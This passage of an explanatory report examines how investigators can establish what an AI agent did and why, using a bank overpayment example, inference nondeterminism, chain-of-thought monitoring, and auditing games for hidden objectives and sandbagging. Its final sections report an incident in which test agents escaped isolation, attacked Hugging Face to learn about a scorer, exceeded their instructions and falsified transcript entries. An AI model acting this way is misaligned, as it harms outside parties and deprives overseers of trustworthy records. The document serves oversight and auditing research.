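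A forger who controls the whole file can still recalculate the later codes. He can also delete the most recent entries, and the shortened chain will pass the check. Ojewale and colleagues therefore suggest that larger systems add digital signatures or register their codes with an outside timestamping service. If the bank sent its latest code to its auditor every evening, nobody could secretly change or delete the entries made up to then.

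The chain protects an entry only after the software writes it. If a faulty harness logs 940 but pays 9,400, the chain will preserve the false entry. Ojewale and colleagues also accept that their trail shows the order of events but not what caused them.

Keeping enough data to rerun a request can also conflict with privacy. Ojewale and colleagues recommend storing as little raw text as possible, and their demonstration logs hashes of each request and reply, with at most a short preview. A hash lets the bank confirm that a copy of the request is genuine, but the bank needs the full text to rerun the invoice. Their design lets the bank keep that text in a separate store with stricter access and put only the hash in the main trail.

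### Why the same input can give a different answer

At temperature 0, the software always takes the token with the highest score, so the same model and input ought to give the same text. In practice they often don't, partly because computers round. Ordinary 64-bit arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits, which makes the result of a sum depend on its order. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) gives this example:

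(0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 = 0

0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) = 0.1

Writing 10^20 + 0.1 exactly takes 22 digits, so in the first line the computer drops the 0.1 before it subtracts. Language models often store numbers in formats that keep only two or three digits, and each forward pass contains an enormous number of additions.

The order of those additions can depend on how busy the server is. The server processes requests from several customers together, as a batch, to save time. In a large batch, each core of the processor can add up one request's numbers from start to finish. In a small batch, some cores would otherwise be idle, so the software may divide one request's sum among several cores and combine their subtotals.

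Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4, 4 and 4. A single core adding them in order first gets 1,004, which rounds to 1,000. The same happens with each remaining 4, so its answer is 1,000. If two cores share the work, one adds 1,000 and 4 to get 1,000, and the other adds 4 and 4 to get 8. Their total of 1,008 rounds to 1,010. The exact answer is 1,012.

An ordinary forward pass contains no operation that depends on which core finishes first, though engineers often blame the variation on cores finishing in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab repeated the same large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on one processor and got identical results each time. If the server received exactly the same set of requests again, it would give exactly the same answers. But customers can't control the other requests, so the variation looks random to them.

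These differences are usually too small to matter, but they can determine which of two nearly tied tokens ranks first, and every later token depends on that choice. Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

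The wording changes far more often than the substance. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gave a smaller Qwen model 1,319 school mathematics problems at three levels of server load. The text changed on 790 of them, but the final answer changed on only 33. An agent reading a clear invoice would therefore probably pay the same amount whether the server was quiet or busy. The exceptions are likely to be cases where two amounts had almost equal scores, which are also the cases most likely to end in a dispute.

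Besides server load, hardware also affects a model's responses. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that responses change with the number and type of processors. The effect was especially large in models that reason at length before answering, because an early difference changes all the reasoning after it.

### What it costs to remove the variation

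Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the affected operations so that they always add each request's numbers in the same order, whatever the batch size. All 1,000 replies about Feynman were then identical. The first version took 55 seconds to produce 1,000 short replies from a small model, compared with 26 seconds for the ordinary software. A faster attention calculation reduced the time to 42 seconds.

Two widely used open-source programs for running language models have since adopted the idea. Less than two weeks later, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced a deterministic mode for one of them, SGLang, with an average slowdown of 34 percent. The other, vLLM, has a similar mode, but vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes it as a beta feature, and operators have to switch it on.

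Most operators have had good reason to leave deterministic modes off. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that, in one test, a single request that needed a repeatable answer cut the whole batch's output by 56 percent, because every request in the batch had to use the slower method. Newer designs cause much less slowdown. Xin and colleagues keep the fast methods but fix in advance the choices the software would otherwise base on the batch. Their system takes 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the ordinary software, while the deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM take 1.67 to 10.3 times as long. *CoRun* (2026) instead pads batches to a fixed size and reports 15 to 324 percent more output than methods that make every operation independent of the batch.

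"Deterministic" may still promise more than these modes deliver. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, define it for a whole system. Take two runs with the same model and set-up, the same prompt, and the same starting state for the sampler. If ℓ_k and ℓ′_k are the scores that the two runs give to all possible tokens at output position k, the system is deterministic when

ℓ_k = ℓ′_k, down to the last bit, at every position that both runs reach

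The runs can differ in more than batch size. The server may also split a long prompt differently, or reuse stored activations in one run and recompute them in the other. On Llama-3.1-8B, vLLM's mode passed all of Qin and colleagues' tests. On Gemma3-4B, every mode they tried in the two programs failed some tests of each kind. With one standard attention method, vLLM's scores did not match in any of the 90 comparisons where only the splitting of the prompt had changed. Requiring the scores to match is a strict test, since they can differ slightly and still produce the same word.

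Qin and colleagues built their own system, whose results matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. They also have a machine-checked proof that its scheduling and its reuse of stored activations don't alter the scores, although the proof relies on some software they didn't verify. Their system is slower than the ordinary modes of both programs. Determinism also doesn't make the answers right, since an agent that paid 9,400 pounds on every invoice would satisfy their definition.

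### Repeating a random draw

Sampling at temperature 1 doesn't prevent an exact replay, because the software computes its random numbers with a formula that starts from the seed. Suppose the formula yields 0.93, and the network assigns "940" a probability of 90 percent and "9" a probability of 8 percent. Numbers below 0.90 select "940" and numbers from 0.90 to 0.98 select "9", so the software writes "9". It will write "9" again if the seed and the probabilities are the same. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* explains how to set a seed for each request.

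A bank that rents its model from a large developer may not have this option. OpenAI's *Reproducible outputs with the seed parameter* promises a best effort to repeat an answer, but no guarantee. Each reply comes with a "fingerprint" that changes when OpenAI updates its servers' configuration, but outputs can differ even when the seed, settings and fingerprint all match. Microsoft's *Reproducible output* says that some variation is "not uncommon" with the same two controls. According to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models, any temperature a customer sets has no effect on Claude Opus 4.7.

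Developers also withdraw old models. The bank can record a version's name, but without the weights it can rerun the invoice only while the developer keeps that version available. The EU's AI Act generally requires logs from high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, but they would be little help with a replay if the developer withdrew the model after four.

### Checking which model produced the output

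The bank also has to trust that the model in its records is the one that ran. A supplier could charge for a large model and quietly use a cheaper one when its servers are busy.

If the system is deterministic, an auditor can rerun some requests and compare the results bit by bit. Rerunning one request in a hundred adds about 1 percent to the computation, on top of whatever the deterministic mode adds to every request. But she needs the weights and a matching set-up. Even Xin and colleagues' outputs match only within one deployment, so an honest supplier could fail the audit if she used a different number of processors. Commercial developers rarely give their weights to outsiders, so she would probably have to work on the developer's own machines.

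A statistical check tolerates small differences. Xin and colleagues mention two such methods, TOPLOC and DiFR. In a simple version, the auditor runs the finished text through a trusted copy of the model and counts how often the copy would have chosen a different token. Checking the text is faster than generating it because the copy can process the whole text in one forward pass, whereas the supplier needed a separate pass for each token.

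Suppose rounding makes an honest supplier's tokens differ 1 percent of the time, and a cheaper substitute's tokens differ 5 percent of the time. Over 1,000 tokens, the auditor would expect about 10 differences from the honest supplier and 50 from the substitute, so she could easily tell them apart. But a payment instruction may have only 20 tokens, and the substitute would have a 36 percent chance (0.95^20) of producing no differences in that many. A check like this can show that a supplier generally uses the right model, but it is much weaker evidence about a single short instruction.

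Cryptographic proofs could let an auditor verify that a single output came from a specific set of weights. The developer first publishes a code that commits it to one set of weights without revealing them. With each answer, the developer supplies a proof that those weights produce that output from the given input. The auditor can check the proof without having the weights or rerunning the network.

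Checking can be much cheaper than computing, as a shortcut that the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds published in the 1970s illustrates. A network's main operation is multiplying large tables of numbers. To check a claimed product C of tables A and B, pick a random list r of zeros and ones and test whether

A(Br) = Cr

For tables with 4,096 rows and columns, the ordinary method of multiplying A and B takes about 69 billion multiplications, while this test takes about 50 million. A wrong C passes each test at most half the time, so after 20 tests with fresh lists, the chance of missing an error is below one in a million. Cryptographic systems use similar but more elaborate checks and also keep the weights secret.

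The developer does most of the work, because producing a proof for a large network takes far more computation than producing the answer. The extra computation is hard to justify for 2,000 invoices a day. Proof systems also usually need exact arithmetic on whole numbers, so a proof may cover a slightly different version of the network from the fast one customers use.

None of these methods covers the software on either side of the model. If the scanner dropped the decimal point, the developer could prove that its model turned an input of 9400 into a payment of 9,400.

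### Several suppliers and a changing web

One company may supply the scanner, another the model and a third the harness. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, point out that each company can usually see only the parts it manages. They describe an employee who tells a workplace chatbot that he feels overwhelmed. A database adds his recent messages about deadlines, an outside service classifies the result as a mental health crisis, and the chatbot responds as if he were in one. His moment of stress leads to a formal report, though each part may have done roughly what its maker designed it to do.

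The lost decimal point is a similar case. The model supplier's log shows an accurate copy of 9400, and the harness maker's log shows an accurate transfer of 9,400. Only someone who compares the scanner's output with the original invoice will find the error.

Companies may not want to share their full logs, so Ojewale and colleagues suggest that each company publish a signed reference to its entry, with a hash of the contents. In a dispute, the scanner company can show the bank the full entry, and the bank can use the hash to check that nobody has changed it. This doesn't help if the company never made the entry or has deleted it, so the bank would need a contract that requires suppliers to keep their records.

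Long chains are also harder to replay. If each call to a model has a 98 percent chance of repeating its text exactly, a task with 5 calls repeats exactly 90 percent of the time, and a task with 50 calls only 36 percent. The bank can limit the problem by saving every intermediate output and rerunning each step from its recorded input, so that a difference at step 3 doesn't affect the test of step 4. The bank also needs to record the order of the steps, because an agent may choose its tools while it works, as Neumann and Singh note, and the bank can't always list them in advance.

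The harness can't rerun a live website. If the agent looked up the amount on the supplier's website, the page may have changed an hour later, so the harness has to save what it received at the time and give the model that copy in the replay. The copy doesn't prove that the website showed other visitors the same page. The harness also has to intercept the agent's actions during the replay so that the bank doesn't pay the supplier another 9,400 pounds.

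### Replaying the invoice

Suppose the bank did all of this. Its records show that the scanner read 940 correctly, that the model wrote 9,400, and that the harness passed the figure on unchanged. That rules out the lost decimal point and the harness fault. The investigator loads the same version of the model and disconnects the payment system. Given the recorded input and seed, the model writes 9,400 again.

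She has shown that this model produces 9,400 from this input under these settings. But she would have got the same result if the "9" had been an unlucky draw, because the recorded seed would repeat that draw.

She can tell an unlucky draw from a settled amount by reading the probabilities during the replay, or by running the invoice with 100 new seeds. If the original payment was an unlucky draw, only about 8 of the 100 runs will start with "9". If 9,400 was the settled amount, most of them will give it. When the replay is exact, she can see which token was most probable before the draw, and so what the intended output was in the thinnest sense.

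Even if 9,400 was the most probable output, the replay doesn't show whether the model meant to pay it in any fuller sense. The network might have copied the amount from the supplier's last three invoices, misread the new one, or produced 9,400 because overpaying served some goal. In each case it would give 9,400 a high probability, so the investigator couldn't tell which had happened no matter how many times they reran the recorded input.

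## Can outside investigators establish what a model was trying to do?

A replay can show the bank's investigator that the agent was set to pay 9,400 pounds, but not why. If the agent wrote a chain of thought before it paid, she can look there for a reason. She can also test the model for hidden aims if its developer gives her enough access.

### What the written reasoning leaves out

Unlike an explanation given afterwards, a chain of thought can influence the action, because the model writes it before acting. If the agent had written "The last three bills were 9,400, so this one should be too," the investigator would have a good lead. But a model doesn't necessarily write down everything that influences it.

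In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers measured how often models' written reasoning leaves out something that influenced their answers. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. If a model switched to the suggested answer when the hint was present, the hint had probably made the difference, and a complete account of its reasoning would mention it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, both now old models, mentioned the hint in 25 percent and 39 percent of these cases. The researchers also trained models in settings where using a loophole earned full marks. The models used it almost every time, but in most of the settings they mentioned it in fewer than 2 percent of cases.

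A hint in the reasoning is therefore much better evidence than the absence of one. Suppose half of a model's answers depend on a hint, and the model mentions the hint in 25 percent of those cases and never otherwise. If the reasoning contains no hint, the probability that the model used one is still

(0.5 × 0.75) / (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.43

The investigator started at 50 percent, so reading the whole chain of thought and finding nothing has barely changed her estimate.

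Using a hint takes almost no work, though, and models have more trouble leaving out reasoning they need. In *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Google DeepMind researchers gave models tasks that were too hard to do without writing out the steps. The models had difficulty hiding what they were doing from a monitor (usually another model that reads the reasoning) unless they had a lot of help. An agent's reasoning would therefore probably contain traces of a fraud that took several days to plan, but it might contain no trace of a decision to copy 9,400 from an old invoice.

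OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025) found that most leading models were fairly easy to monitor, and that longer reasoning generally made them easier to monitor. Future models may not be as easy to monitor. In September 2026, OpenAI said that the reasoning of its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, is harder to monitor.

Training can also make the reasoning less informative. When OpenAI researchers penalised a model for writing plans to cheat on programming tests, it eventually learned to keep cheating without writing about it. An auditor should ask the developer whether training ever rewarded or punished the reasoning text. If it did, the model may have learned to write innocent-looking reasoning regardless of what it is trying to do.

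### Finding a secret that someone put there

An investigator who reads a model's chain of thought to work out its aim usually can't check her conclusion, because nobody knows the real aim. Researchers address this problem with auditing games, in which one group trains a hidden aim into a model and another group tries to find it.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) describes a game in which Anthropic researchers had four teams look for a model's hidden objective. The model had learned to do whatever it expected the scoring system used in training to reward, even if users wouldn't want it. For example, it put chocolate in recipes where chocolate didn't belong. The researchers had also trained it not to reveal this objective. The three teams that found it had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send the model prompts. The successful teams tried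 unusual prompts, examined the model's internal features and searched the data. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) attributes their success largely to the training data. But the fourth team also lacked the weights, so the result doesn't show how much each kind of access contributed.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) set a harder problem in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. Sandbagging means hiding an ability by doing badly on tests. One team at the UK AI Security Institute prepared five models. Two underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and the other three were harmless. The team also gave some of the models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the investigators.

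The investigating team spent 160 person-hours reading the models' answers, trying different prompts and looking for signs of deception in their activations. It classified one of the five models correctly and wrongly accused all three harmless ones. It then had another 80 hours in which it could also train the models, and classified two of the five correctly. Tossing a coin for each model would get two and a half right on average.

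Training was still the best method they had. After training on a single correct answer to a test question, both sandbagging models performed at their full ability. But the same training sometimes improved the harmless models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been hiding anything. That may not matter to a developer who only wants to measure what a model can do, but it matters to an auditor who has to report whether the model was concealing an ability.

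The game may have been harder than most real cases, because the first team had directly trained the models to underperform and the models didn't reason about it in writing. But it may have been easier in one respect, because a model with a goal of its own could resist the training that worked here, as Taylor and colleagues warn. They don't estimate a general success rate, because the game involved so few models and only one investigating team.

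Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an AI investigator in *AuditBench* so they could repeat the game many times. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Most of the models rarely admitted to it when asked. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each examination. The table gives the share of examinations in which at least one guess was right.

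| Tools available to the investigator | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5 percent |
| Chat, plus having the model continue many plain texts | 58.0 percent |
| Chat, plus having the model write many user messages | 53.2 percent |
| Chat, plus many replies with planted openings | 51.6 percent |
| Chat, plus transcripts from an automated auditing program | 30.9 percent |
| Chat, plus activations altered to make the model more honest | 22.3 percent |

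For the three best tools, a helper model wrote a wide variety of prompts. One hidden behaviour was to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. When a tool had the model under investigation write the user's side of a conversation, that model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator followed this up and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 examinations of one version of the model and 14 of 16 of another. The investigator rarely identified it through chat alone.

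Tools that read or altered activations did less well. On the models easiest to audit, they raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. On the hardest models, no tool of any kind improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. In one case the activations correctly pointed to the format of programming competitions, but the investigator asked general questions about coding and never discovered that the model was faking solutions by writing in the expected test results. A more capable investigator might have made the connection. Making a model more "honest" did harm, partly because it then confessed to faults it didn't have.

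Even the best of these results would fall short of an audit finding, because an audit that made ten allegations about a company would be unacceptable if only one were true. The games also concern what a model tends to do. If the investigator discovered that the bank's agent tended to favour one supplier, she would still have to show that this tendency had caused the disputed payment.

### What an auditor needs access to

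In *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue that auditors need more than the ability to send prompts and read answers. With only that access, an auditor can miss failures on inputs she doesn't think to try. She can't examine parts of the system separately, so she may not know whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter around it. Any explanation she infers from the answers may be wrong and gives the developer little help in finding the fault.

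With the weights, she could search more efficiently for inputs that cause failures, read and alter activations, and train the model further to bring out abilities it doesn't show. Casper and co-authors also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access to training data, code, documentation and the results of the company's own tests. Companies worry that this would expose their secrets, so the paper suggests having auditors work on the company's premises or through restricted software, with legal agreements limiting what they can take away.

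The auditing games partly support this argument. Training data seems to have been important in Anthropic's game, and the UK investigators did best when they could train the models. *AuditBench* appears to support the other side, since tools that didn't use the activations did much better than those that did. But those tools required more access than an ordinary customer gets. Recent Claude models, for example, don't accept prewritten openings to their replies, and a chat service seldom lets customers have the model continue plain text or write the user's messages. So the bank's investigator could have less access than the investigators in that study who supposedly had the least.

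Even full access does not guarantee success, since some backdoors would be undetectable to an examiner with the weights. Access to records may be more useful than prompts or weights for establishing what a system did last month.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of computer security exercises. Each agent had to break into a practice program through a specified flaw and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

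METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) tries to explain why. METR is a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems. Two of its staff and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no payment from the company but accepted free use of its models, worth about $400,000.

By the end, the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and full chain of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They had also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. On the first two visits, however, they worked from at most about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When they tried to trace 15 messages about the attack to the agents that wrote them, they succeeded with only three. OpenAI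 repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30 percent of the relevant activity.

OpenAI then supplied almost 1,200 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. The investigators already had some of these. They drew 100 messages at random and tried to trace who wrote each one. They found the exact action that produced 93 of them and found no author for one. METR concludes that the agents in its collection wrote well over 95 percent of the messages. That slightly overstates the evidence, because one failure in 100 is compatible with a true figure of about 95 percent. Parts of many transcripts were also missing, so the collection contained a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board.

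The larger collection made the findings more secure and also changed them. The investigators didn't learn until their third visit that some agents had successfully falsified entries in their own transcripts. If they had stopped after the second visit, their published account of the agents' behaviour would have left this out.

### What the agents were after

METR concludes that most of the agents were more interested in finding out how the test was scored than in finding its answers. Fortune (2026) had reported in July that the agents were looking in Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass the test.

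Earlier events help explain this. The instructions said that an agent would fail if it got the flag in any way other than through the specified flaw. For an estimated 30 to 40 percent of ExploitGym's target programs, getting the flag through that flaw was unintentionally impossible. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that within four hours the agents developed a cheat that let them work out the flag for any exercise without breaking in. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym, and their reasoning shows that they expected an automatic scorer to read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained that way. They hoped that Hugging Face held records from other ExploitGym runs that would show how the scorer worked.

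The agents could therefore already produce the flags when they attacked. Since the flags were almost guaranteed without the attack, getting them was not the purpose of the attack under Ward and co-authors' definition of intention. The argument is less conclusive for agents that still hoped to find a legitimate solution, which would have satisfied the scorer they imagined, but many had become confident that their exercise had none.

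The investigators also had an AI model label the motives in the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. The model could label several motives for one agent.

| Motive found in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
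| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the practice program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The first two figures are too close to show whether the agents were after the scorer or the answers. When the model had to choose each agent's main motive, it chose the scorer for about 60 percent and solutions or other agents' records for about 30 percent. METR had no time to check the labels in detail and warns that these two motives were often hard to tell apart, because an agent might want someone else's record in order to learn about the scorer. The figure of 97 is therefore weaker evidence than the fact that the agents already had a way to get the flags.

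In fact, OpenAI had not set up a scorer to read the transcripts, and the agents could have passed by handing in the flags they had worked out. An investigator who knew the real scoring rules but had not read the agents' reasoning would have found the attack on Hugging Face pointless, or assumed the agents wanted the answers. To identify the motive, she would have to know what the agents had read about the test and what they wrongly concluded from it.

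OpenAI's technical report, published on the same day, attributes the attack to the agents' "goal of solving the evaluation tasks" and says the agents expected to find solutions on Hugging Face. This partly agrees with METR's account, since learning about the scorer was a way to pass, and as Anscombe pointed out, one act can have several true descriptions. But most of the evidence suggests that the agents were trying to get a pass for an exercise that couldn't be solved, which is different from trying to solve it. OpenAI's shorter summary is closer to this view, because it describes the actions as misaligned with the goals of the assigned tasks. A bank would care about the same distinction between an agent trying to pay a supplier and one trying to make the ledger show a payment.

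The evidence that agents knew they were exceeding their instructions is even stronger. Many wrote that Hugging Face was out of scope, and some questioned whether the attack was ethical. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another decided the activity was malicious and stayed out of it. The investigators found that between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

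### Can the investigators trust their evidence?

At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7 percent, contained falsified entries, in which the recorded command or result didn't match what had happened. All the examples the investigators found were small, obvious tests. They looked for subtler cases and found none, but they point out that a successful falsification might not be visible in the transcript. They think it unlikely that agents had altered the message board, but couldn't rule it out.

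The agents apparently made no attempt to falsify their chains of thought. Even agents trying to make their transcripts look innocent wrote out in their reasoning how they planned to fake them, apparently assuming that the scorer wouldn't read it. METR suggests that the agents may have been this open because OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought. This openness makes the incriminating passages more credible, much as investigators give weight to a private note admitting to fraud.

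What the reasoning leaves out is weaker evidence of a model's aims than what it includes. The investigators found many passages about getting past automated security checks but very few about deceiving people, and those few were weak examples. This is some evidence that the agents weren't trying to deceive anyone, because such a plan might have taken several written steps. But the experiments with hints show that models often omit a simple influence from their reasoning, and METR accepts that its search could have missed clearer cases.

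The investigators also couldn't read most of the evidence themselves, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. They had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, do most of the reading. About 5 percent of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. GPT-5.6 Sol made mistakes that took the investigators some time to notice. In one case it missed a large amount of data, and in another it invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Its summaries also tended to reflect the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. For example, one agent had given malicious code a harmless-sounding label, and the summary did not make clear that this was deceptive.

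The investigators didn't catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying but aren't confident that they would have. The summaries came from a model closely related to the one under investigation, so checking them with another developer's model would reduce the risk of shared bias. The investigators could also have written some transcripts with known motives, mixed them in with the real ones and counted how many the model labelled correctly. Without a measured error rate, it's hard to know how far to trust the 60 and 30 percent figures.

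### What they could not settle

The most direct test of the agents' motive would have been to run them again after telling them that nobody would check how they got the flag. If they had then submitted the flag and left Hugging Face alone, the scorer would have been the reason for the attack. Although the investigators had an unusually full record, they couldn't run this test on the main model, an internal research model that powered about 95 percent of the attackers. OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either.

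They also don't explain how the model came to behave this way. That would require evidence about its training, which was outside the agreed scope. The scope also excluded whether the attack was part of a wider pattern and whether the agents would have done something worse. One OpenAI researcher suggested that training the agents to cooperate could explain why they followed each other's instructions, but the investigators didn't test this. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to be able to trace such behaviour to particular training runs, and that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

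OpenAI chose the dates that the investigation covered and could remove anything confidential from the published report. It allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so outside readers have to rely on paraphrases for much of it. METR states that it disclosed in the report any other removal that was important to its conclusions. It also admits it worried that its editing decisions might discourage other companies from inviting investigators. That worry is a threat to independence, even though no money changed hands, because the investigators needed the company's permission to see anything.

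The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, judged that nobody can yet reliably explain why a model produces a particular output. The Hugging Face findings are compatible with this because they concern an aim that hundreds of agents pursued for days, which left traces in thousands of messages and actions. A few false transcripts or misjudgments by the AI reader would hardly change the overall picture, whereas a single such error could make an explanation of one output wrong. The investigators could say with some confidence what most of the agents were trying to get from Hugging Face, but they couldn't have said why one agent chose a certain word in a certain message.

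The bank's overpayment could resemble either case. If the agent had looked up the approval limit, chosen amounts just below it and done this with several invoices from the same supplier, the record would support a finding that it was overpaying on purpose. A single payment of 9,400 pounds, with only "Pay the invoice" in the reasoning, would not be enough evidence, and the investigator would have to rerun the invoice with the likely causes removed one at a time. If the agent pays 940 pounds when the supplier's three earlier invoices are removed, the overpayment is much less likely to have been deliberate.
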